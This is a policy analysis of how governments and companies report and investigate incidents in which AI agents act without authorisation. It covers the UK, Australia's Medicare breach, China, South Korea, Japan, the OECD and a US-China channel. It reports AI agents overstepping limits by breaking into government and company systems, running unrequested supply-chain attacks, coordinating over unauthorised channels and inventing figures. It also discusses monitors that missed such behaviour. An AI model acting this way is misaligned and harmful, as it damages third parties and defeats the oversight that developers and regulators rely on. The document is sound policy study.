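The institute publishes some of its results. In September it reported tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a simulated supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against targets outside its task, without being asked to. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These tests are much closer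 to what happened at Hugging Face than tests of hacking skill alone would be.

Such results are the best argument for voluntary access. OpenAI had to supply an unreleased model with some of its protections removed, and a company may do that more readily for a body that can't fine it. The institute can also change its tests quickly when a new model arrives, without waiting for Parliament to amend a statute.

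The weakness is that the institute can lose access. It said in a letter published in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Narayan said he was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not fully solve the problem, because the US government could still stop American companies from sharing the model.

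The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. If the institute found a model too dangerous to release, it could publish its findings and advise ministers, but it couldn't stop the release.

### The debate over a UK bill

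On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face breach. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether they were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

Ten days later, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. According to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor's *AI & Human Rights* (2026), the regulator could test systems before they go on the market and withdraw risky ones.

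The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, and it finished taking evidence before many of the year's AI incidents became public. One of its main complaints is that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. This matters less when an agent escapes from a developer's own test, because no customer is involved. The power to test systems before they go on the market would be more relevant, but it might miss a model that a company never intends to sell.

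The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed escapes more directly in its report of 18 November, which asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a new regulator could pause high-risk training and testing as well as block a release. The power to pause would cover a case like that of OpenAI's internal research model, on which the European Commission may struggle to act.

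The committee wants to keep this regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. Under its plan, ministers would decide what risks are acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. This could preserve some of the trust that voluntary testing depends on, because the testers wouldn't impose penalties. It would also mean the institute didn't have to investigate its own incidents, such as the one in July when its test runs reached the live internet.

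The UK government has not committed to such a law. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights describes its approach as focused on growth, with some steps to reduce national security risks. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is also examining whether the planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill deals adequately with companies' safety tests and incident reports (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

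### The Medicare breach as a timeline

An internal OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal after it was asked to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament.

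| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
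| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber coordinator hear of it | 92 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, which was still the date in California.

In its email to the agency's public inbox, OpenAI wrote that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the privacy implications minor.

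Accounts differ on how many other sites OpenAI's agents entered. Information Age's report on the October hearing mentions at least five federal and state government websites in total.

### Did any law require earlier notice?

Australian law probably did not require those responsible for the agent to report the breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent accessed the data without breaking any current law. The Privacy Act requires an organisation to report certain breaches of personal information that it holds, but Services Australia held this data and the agent apparently took nothing personal. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act places its reporting duties on those responsible for the infrastructure, not on an outsider who breaks in.

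It is less clear whether the access was a crime than the press report suggests. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so it never tested the question. Intent would probably be hard to prove, since OpenAI had asked its agent for research and the agent chose to hack. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke seems to have had this in mind when he said that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

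### What the inquiry heard

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. He also said its staff had contacted technical staff at the agency because they had treated the breach as a technical matter, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

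If his explanation is accurate, OpenAI acted in good faith, but the result was still poor. The company chose the date, recipient and wording of the notice. It described a break-in by its own agent as a "security vulnerability" in the portal.

A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. A 72-hour limit running from 12 August would have required notice by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent it. But the agent had broken in 54 days before 12 August, and shortening that period would have required faster detection. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors training in real time, and that this let it notify the state of New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours.

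The case also provides some evidence that AI companies disclose incidents voluntarily. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and in many cases it probably had no legal duty to do so. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites.

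Kwon said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting because it would set "clear expectations". A common rule would also stop OpenAI's rivals from gaining an advantage by not reporting.

### Australia's planned rules

The inquiry sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. The advice proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Developers that deploy frontier models and agents in Australia would have to track incidents and report them by clear deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

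On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the main ones, which are that the government should consider compulsory, time-bound reporting that includes "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", and look for ways to support timely reports of near misses. A duty worded this way could cover an agent that escapes without harming anyone. But the review only recommends that officials consider such a duty, and does not create one or set a start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

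Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator. It could penalise companies that breach security obligations, refuse independent checks or fail to report cyber incidents rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The existing AI Safety Institute would test AI models. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not said how quickly companies would have to report incidents.

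Australia is also considering a criminal offence for a developer that "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent its model from causing harm. This would avoid the problem of intent, because prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions. In the Medicare case, they could ask why an agent with reduced safeguards had access to the live internet. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, favours criminal liability for the people in charge because he thinks AI companies are too rich for fines to hurt. Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws.

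Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the 46 recommendations in the inquiry's final report. The recommendations would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems and activities. Laboratories that train models abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. This alternative is needed because evaluators stationed only in Australia could not watch a test in California.

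The report also recommends "limited-use" protection for what companies must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could not use that information to impose penalties, but they could still investigate independently and penalise a company for what they found. This would give a company's lawyers less reason to delay disclosure. It could also make enforcement difficult after incidents like the Medicare breach, where almost all the evidence came from OpenAI.

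## China, South Korea, Japan and international reporting schemes

If an agent being tested in California broke into a company in China, South Korea or Japan, the victim would often have to report the breach, but the developer probably wouldn't. China gives victims only hours to report. South Korea requires frontier developers to prepare for incidents but sets no deadline for reporting them, and Japan relies on companies to cooperate when officials ask questions.

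Governments also have few ways to warn each other about such an agent. The OECD and G7 schemes collect information for study and comparison. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for urgent messages, but they haven't published rules for using it.

### China's deadlines for cybersecurity incidents

Since 1 November 2025, anyone who builds or runs a network in China, or provides services through one, has had to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents. Under the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, translated in China Law Library, an incident must harm networks, systems or data and have an adverse effect on the country, society and the economy, so an agent that gets in and does no harm falls outside the definition. DLA Piper (2025) lists human factors, software defects and cyberattacks among the possible causes, so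 the victim of an escaped agent doesn't have to decide whether the agent was an attacker or a faulty product.

| Who reports | First report | Onward report to the national regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | 1 hour, to the responsible regulator and the police | Half an hour, for the two highest grades |
| Central government bodies and their affiliates | 2 hours, to their own cyberspace office | 1 hour, for the two highest grades |
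| Everyone else | 4 hours, to the provincial cyberspace regulator | 1 hour |

China has four grades of incident, and operators must report the top three. The December 2023 draft of the grading guidelines put an incident in the highest grade if, for example, it exposed the personal data of more than 100 million people or caused direct losses of at least 100 million yuan (about $14 million). The lowest reportable grade began at one million people or 5 million yuan, though the final figures may differ. The draft also made the theft of any amount of important data reportable if it threatened national security, so an agent that copied a few files from a Chinese chip designer could trigger a report.

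The first report includes leads on the possible attacker, the method and the flaws used. An operator that can't assess the causes in time may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. A full analysis is due within 30 days of the incident being resolved. Regulators may reduce or waive penalties for an operator that took proper precautions and reported as required, which goes further than the EU's assurance that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. But staff could be less candid because the full analysis must also cover who was responsible, and individuals at fault face heavier penalties if a late or misleading report causes significant harm.

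Operators must also require their cybersecurity and maintenance contractors, by contract, to tell them about incidents. Testing an AI model isn't clearly either kind of service, so the rule may not cover an outside evaluator that sees an agent escape its environment.

These duties don't reach a developer that runs its tests and its network in California. China's Network Data Security Regulations provide for legal liability when data processing abroad harms China's security or the rights of its citizens and organisations. That might allow a case against the developer after an attack, but it doesn't oblige the developer to report the attack. If a Chinese laboratory's agent harmed only a foreign company, the laboratory might not have to report either, because the definition refers to effects on "the country". Its duty would be clearer if the agent had also damaged the laboratory's own network.

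### What China requires of AI services

China's Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exclude organisations that develop the technology but don't offer it to the public there. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their products in mainland China, so the measures don't cover them. The measures also don't cover a Chinese laboratory's tests of an unreleased model.

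A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, remove it, adjust the model and tell the authorities. It must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. That duty would cover a customer who told an agent to break into a bank's servers, but it would not fit well if the agent broke in while doing harmless research, because the customer would have done nothing illegal.

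In China, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a safety assessment and must file details of their algorithms with the regulator. A provider submits its model to the provincial cyberspace office, which passes the application on to the national regulator. The technical requirements of February 2024, which later became a national standard, call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers must find at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers acceptable. The 31 listed risks mostly concern content, such as political material, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a chatbot could pass easily and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised with hacking tools.

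China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published by the national cybersecurity standards committee, addresses loss of control. The first version, from September 2024, warned that AI might in future acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from people. Acquiring outside resources resembles what OpenAI's agents did when they used strangers' accounts to store stolen credentials. Version 2.0, from September 2025, adds preventing loss of control to the framework's principles.

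The framework is non-binding guidance, but the incident rules and the generative AI measures are binding. The standard for the safety assessment is formally voluntary, though a provider that ignored it would struggle to complete the filing. China's legislature also amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, as JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026) notes. The amended law commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks, but does not specifically require developers to report an escape.

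### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the American state laws. Its safety duties apply to AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet further criteria, including how advanced the technology is. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

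Those results might show that an agent had escaped, but the act sets no deadline for telling the ministry about an individual incident. A developer could follow an excellent response plan after a breach and still not tell the government for months.

The act explicitly covers conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users. European Commission officials have tried to read almost the same test into the EU's AI Act. An attack on a Korean company by an agent in California could meet the South Korean test. It is less certain that the safety duties apply to a research model nobody outside the company can use, because the act defines an AI developer as a business that develops AI *and provides it*. Large foreign companies without a Korean address must appoint a local representative, whom the ministry can contact after an incident.

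If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, inspect premises and order the company to stop or correct what it is doing. A developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it ignores such an order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year, so no fines are due before late January 2027. During that time it plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. None of the known agent incidents of 2026 would clearly have qualified.

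### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's act has no compute threshold, no compulsory evaluation and no fines. Article 7 requires businesses that develop, provide or use AI to cooperate with government measures. Under Article 16, the government analyses cases in which AI research or use with an improper purpose or method has infringed people's rights and interests, and gives businesses guidance and advice.

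Article 16 covers research and development as well as finished products, so it can apply to test incidents. Japanese officials could reasonably treat a hacking test in a poorly isolated environment as an improper method and ask the developer what went wrong, even if nobody planned to sell the model.

But officials would first have to hear about the incident, and the act doesn't require anyone to tell them. A foreign developer that declined to answer would face no penalty, though it would risk its reputation and its relations with the government. That risk might be enough to persuade a company with many Japanese customers to answer, but it would probably have less effect on a small laboratory with none.

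### Who would report an agent from abroad

The table shows the first reports that would be due in each country if an agent under test in California broke into an online shop and copied the records of two million customers. For China, it uses the thresholds in the 2023 draft.

| Country of the shop | The shop's first report | The developer's duty to report the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| China | Within 4 hours, to the provincial cyberspace regulator | None under the incident rules or the AI measures |
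| South Korea | Within 24 hours, to the science ministry or its internet security agency; within 72 hours, to the privacy regulator | No deadline, though the break-in may appear in its safety results |
| Japan | Usually within three to five days, to the privacy regulator | None, though it must cooperate with government measures |

The South Korean and Japanese deadlines come from general laws on networks and personal data. South Korea's one practical advantage is that its science ministry oversees both intrusion reports and the AI Basic Act. If a shop reported an unknown intruder and a developer later described a matching escape in its results, the ministry would hold both documents, though its staff would still have to compare them.

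### The OECD format and the G7 questionnaire

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It is a template with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The fields cover what happened and when, the type and severity of harm, the people and industries affected, and the system's data, model and task. Governments and companies can adopt it, but nobody has to file a report with the OECD.

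The OECD defines an incident more broadly than the EU does. Its definition covers harm to property even if it isn't serious, disruption of critical infrastructure even if it's reversible, and breaches of intellectual property law. The copying of Hugging Face's private code would fit this definition fairly easily. The OECD also has a category for "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The training run of 20 September would fit that category.

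The OECD's monitor searches the web for media reports of incidents, as Wei and Heim describe. It can help researchers count and compare cases, but a break-in won't appear until journalists report it. The common template could be more useful if regulators adopted it, because the AI Office and the South Korean ministry could then match two accounts of the same event more easily. The template has no contact list or secure line for urgent messages.

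Under the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire on how companies follow it. Companies describe how they identify risks, test models, secure them and manage incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

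A company can thus explain its incident procedure without disclosing any incidents. Its answers could still embarrass it if its conduct didn't match them. But the reports are periodic, so they can't alert a government to an ongoing breach, such as an agent inside a power company's network.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, but kept export controls on chips out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version uses "AI" instead of "SI" (super intelligence), Trump's preferred term, but is otherwise nearly identical, according to *U.S. And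 China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Bessent added on 10 November that each side would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving *its own* models, according to a Russian-language account by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. This reverses the usual arrangement in cybersecurity law, where the victim reports.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). United Daily News reported that Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng were due to lead the next round of talks on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an outcome.

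The investor Stephen Wu points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the US and China still have to agree on what counts as an incident and who will answer the channel on each side. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, expects that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A Chinese equivalent of the Hugging Face breach would probably qualify under Triolo's description but not Chan's.

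Triolo's trigger could produce many messages, since OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents with its agents. Chan's would produce fewer, but it might exclude a quiet intrusion into a military supplier that Beijing took for American espionage. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack wasn't under way. This suggests a third test of whether the other government could mistake the incident for an attack by the state, even if the damage is small.

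A government also can't share information it doesn't have. Triolo says the United States and China would first need domestic rules that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule, and China's rules may not cover harm that occurs only abroad.

The difference in speed could be dangerous. If an American agent broke into a Chinese cloud company and staff identified a reportable incident at 10:00, the provincial regulator should know by 14:00 and the national regulator by 15:00. OpenAI took 12 days to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. If an American developer were as slow again, the first message on the channel would be a question from the Chinese government, and the US government would have to ask each laboratory whether the agent was theirs.

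Even a prompt answer might not be believed, because a government that had ordered an attack could blame a runaway agent. The agent's logs would be the best evidence against that suspicion, but sharing them might reveal how the model works or what else it can do. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Regular contact between the same technical staff would help by giving them some basis for judging each other's word before an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly call for "a habit of talking".

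The channel would also serve only two governments, so it would not have sped up OpenAI's warning to Australia about the Medicare portal.

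## Proposals for reporting near misses and investigating agent incidents

A government can warn others about an escaped agent only if someone reports the escape, and most existing laws require a report only after serious harm. By late 2026, several governments were considering broader reporting duties, and OpenAI had adopted its own disclosure rules. The proposals differ on what should trigger a report, how much to protect a company that files one, and who should investigate afterwards.

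### Harm or behaviour

A harm-based trigger requires a company to report when somebody has suffered a listed kind of damage, while a behaviour-based trigger requires a report when an agent has done something unauthorised, such as entering someone else's server, whether or not it caused damage.

The main advantage of a harm-based trigger is certainty, since people can usually agree that a patient has died or that a database is gone. It also lets the regulator concentrate on the worst cases. But a developer often can't see the harm. OpenAI could learn from its logs that an agent had copied a file from Hugging Face, but only Hugging Face would know how much harm that would cause. The harm also depends heavily on luck, since the same escape might end at a locked login page in one run and in a hospital's records in the next.

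A behaviour-based trigger relies on evidence that the developer already has. Its weakness is that a company can dispute what counts as "unauthorised". In the four break-ins that Anthropic has assessed, the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access but never stated which systems were in scope. A company could argue that an agent with such loose instructions had not broken any of them, which would give it a reason to keep them loose. A law can prevent this by treating access to any system as unauthorised unless the instructions permit it.

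The definition of the behaviour should also not depend on the agent leaving its test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions. A trigger based on escape would miss this case because the model already had access.

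The duty to report also should not depend on what the model believed. In July, Anthropic thought its models had attacked real companies because the models mistook them for part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to reach this view, whereas a developer can tell from a log within hours that an agent uploaded a malicious package.

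Exemptions from reporting rules need particular care. Wei and Heim describe American state laws that excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data. Companies relied on the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A general exemption for "testing" would probably be just as attractive to AI developers.

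### Near misses and the aviation model

Near misses are valuable mainly because they are so common, and an authority that receives reports only of harm has very few incidents to learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events.

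The best-known scheme for collecting reports of near misses is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1975 and has received more than two million. Pilots and other aviation workers report their mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the details that identify the reporter, and the aviation regulator can't use the report to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can't issue penalties either, and it lets outside experts and the companies involved take part, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

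Copying these features doesn't guarantee success. NASA runs a similar scheme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that an AI scheme could have the same problems. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Unions help run some of the aviation schemes, but AI developers' staff have almost none.

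Another difference is that a pilot usually knows about his or her own mistake, whereas the evidence that an agent broke into a server is in the company's logs, which perhaps nobody has read. A confidential channel would help engineers report decisions such as letting a test continue after an alert, but it couldn't replace a duty on the company. Because there are few frontier developers, a legislator could require all of them to take part, which would avoid the railways' problem.

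Legal protection is the most contested feature. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports couldn't be used in court. But full immunity would let a company escape any penalty for a reckless test by reporting it. The Australian inquiry's "limited-use" proposal is a reasonable compromise, because a regulator could still punish misconduct it discovered independently. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government's announcement of 10 November doesn't address this protection, though the agencies' review leaves room for it. A law could also limit the protection to reports filed on time.

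Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents at an online meeting of leaders on 28 October, citing aviation as the model. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, willing countries would first agree on common categories of incident, including near misses, and then work out how to share the information securely. Starting with a small pilot makes sense, though it would still depend on each country's companies reporting incidents to their own government.

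### Would regulators be flooded?

Critics of a low threshold worry that important reports would disappear among trivial ones. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the numbers.

In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude broke into other organisations' systems. Four of the six break-ins were at the same organisation, so there would have been three reports. At that rate, ten million runs of the same kind would produce about 210 reports.

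But those runs were unusually risky. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including ordinary training and tests unrelated to hacking. If all of them had been as risky as the first group, it would have found roughly 10,000 incidents. It found four, involving seven runs. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the July search had missed.

This estimate is too low for a broad reporting trigger, because Anthropic counted only cases about as serious as the first ones. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations are probably a better guide. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter expected at most 15 developers to have systemic-risk duties. If each sent 100 reports a year, regulators would receive 1,500, or about six per working day. The aviation scheme has averaged around 40,000 reports a year.

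A duty to report every automated alert would produce a flood of reports. The first stage of Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 2.3 million for each break-in the search found. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, warns that a flag means only that somebody needs to review what the agent did. Developers should therefore have to report once they have good reason to believe that an agent acted without authorisation, and alerts that turn out to be harmless should stay inside the company.

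### When many agents cause one incident

Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the EU's draft guidance on Article 73 assumes an incident involves one system and one event. The Hugging Face breach, which involved roughly 700 agents, is a good test of the single-system assumption.

If OpenAI had switched off any one of the agents, the attack would probably have gone ahead, so on a strict reading of the draft's causation test, no single agent caused it. The AI Office can avoid this absurd result by treating all of OpenAI's agents as one system, so the criticism of the test doesn't prevent a report in this case.

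OpenAI reports that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels and adopted goals from one another. An investigator who examined each agent separately could miss the most important fault, which was that the agents could communicate at all.

The draft's test is harder to apply when agents from two companies cause the same harm. Suppose that agents from developers A and B each send a small website enough traffic to knock it offline. Under the draft's test, each company could say that its agents made no difference, because the other's would have taken the site down anyway. The Code of Practice would cover both companies. A behaviour-based trigger avoids the problem because each company reports what its own agents did and the regulator works out the combined effect.

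Such a trigger helps less with the second assumption, that an incident is a single event. Fernández Ashman and colleagues point to an attack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which state-linked hackers divided their operation into small tasks that each looked innocent to Claude. The hackers had asked for every task, so no single step was an agent acting without authorisation. A rule on misuse by customers would suit that case better.

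A legislator could require companies to judge related actions together when agents act on their own. One post on the German-language wiki was trivial, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

### Finding out what the agents did

A reporting trigger has no effect if the developer never looks for incidents. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR's investigation. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after six months, it might never have found the incident.

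Break-ins are too rare to find reliably by reading a sample of the logs. A person choosing runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 of the 141,006 in Anthropic's first review to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six with break-ins. Companies therefore have to search automatically, but automated searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents. One type, which checks the model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. New monitors that can block an agent while it works caught the behaviour reliably.

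A law on logging could respond to these failures with four duties:

- Record every network connection on equipment that the agents can't alter, since an agent may forge its own records.
- Keep the records of training and testing for at least a year.
- Search all of them every month for contact with outside systems, and tell the regulator how many runs the search covered and how it worked.
- Plant records of invented escapes from time to time, to check that the search finds them.

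Cost is a fair objection, given how much OpenAI spends on searching past runs. But a smaller developer would have fewer runs to search, and checking network connections should cost much less than having a model read every transcript. Privacy is a bigger concern once customers use an agent, because the logs then contain their documents and messages. The duty could begin with training and testing, where most of the known incidents occurred.

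Logging would have to be compulsory. Wei and Heim warn that firms sometimes deliberately keep fewer records for fear that the records will be used against them in court. A duty to report without a duty to keep logs could make this worse, because companies with the poorest records would have the least to report.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI already applies a behaviour-based trigger to itself. It had not disclosed the wiki activity because, it said, the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. On 16 September it published new criteria in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. ("Misalignment" means that a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.)

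The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, from development to public use. An incident needn't cause harm or be part of a wider pattern to be covered, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The framework's scope is broader than that of any frontier AI law now in force.

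Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three publication tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those that involve third parties, go on a slower track with no fixed deadline, though OpenAI may publish an initial notice sooner.

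The slower track is the main weakness. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have gone on this track. The company has thus set firm targets for the mildest cases but none for the cases where outsiders most need a warning. Complex investigations take longer, which is a reason to delay the full report but not the first notice.

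The first six cases show what kinds of incidents such a trigger covers. In one, a model searched public code repositories for other people's exposed access keys, then invented earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. In another, agents in supposedly separate training runs exchanged answers through OpenAI's internal software repository, much as the agents did before the Hugging Face attack. A rule limited to a list of serious harms wouldn't require a report of either case, yet other developers could use both to check their own systems.

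OpenAI chose which cases to publish, however, and says that they aren't a full account and don't indicate how often such behaviour occurs. The earliest case dated from October 2025, eleven months before publication. Staff who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership, but nobody outside the company can overrule the decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts OpenAI's complaint that there was no clear standard for misalignment that causes no measurable harm. Legislators could adopt the framework's categories, set a deadline for disclosure and have an outside body decide which cases must be disclosed.

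### Who should report, and who should investigate

Developers hold most of the evidence about incidents, but other people often notice them first. Wei and Heim describe how the United States records aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. An estimated 91% of these collisions are reported to the aviation regulator. One main system supplies most of the reports, and at least ten others fill gaps. Air traffic staff contribute 7% of the reports and add detail to another 7% that someone else had already filed.

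This is a good argument for accepting reports about AI from evaluators, victims and researchers as well as developers. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the EU's draft guidance for giving outsiders no structured way to report. Outsiders also need a single place to report, because the owner of a hacked website can't be expected to know which authority supervises AI models. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of chemical spills and railway accidents and passes them to the right agency.

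The White House wants developers to report incidents themselves. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the administration's new Super Intelligence Force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. A defence department may be able to act quickly on a report, but it may also keep the contents secret, which would stop other companies from learning much from it.

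GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation after an incident is reported. The developer usually decides whether to have one and on what terms. Anthropic's agreement with METR is much better than the terms OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigation. It runs for eight weeks instead of six days, can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows staff to share confidential information. Anthropic was free to offer less, but a law could make terms like these the minimum.

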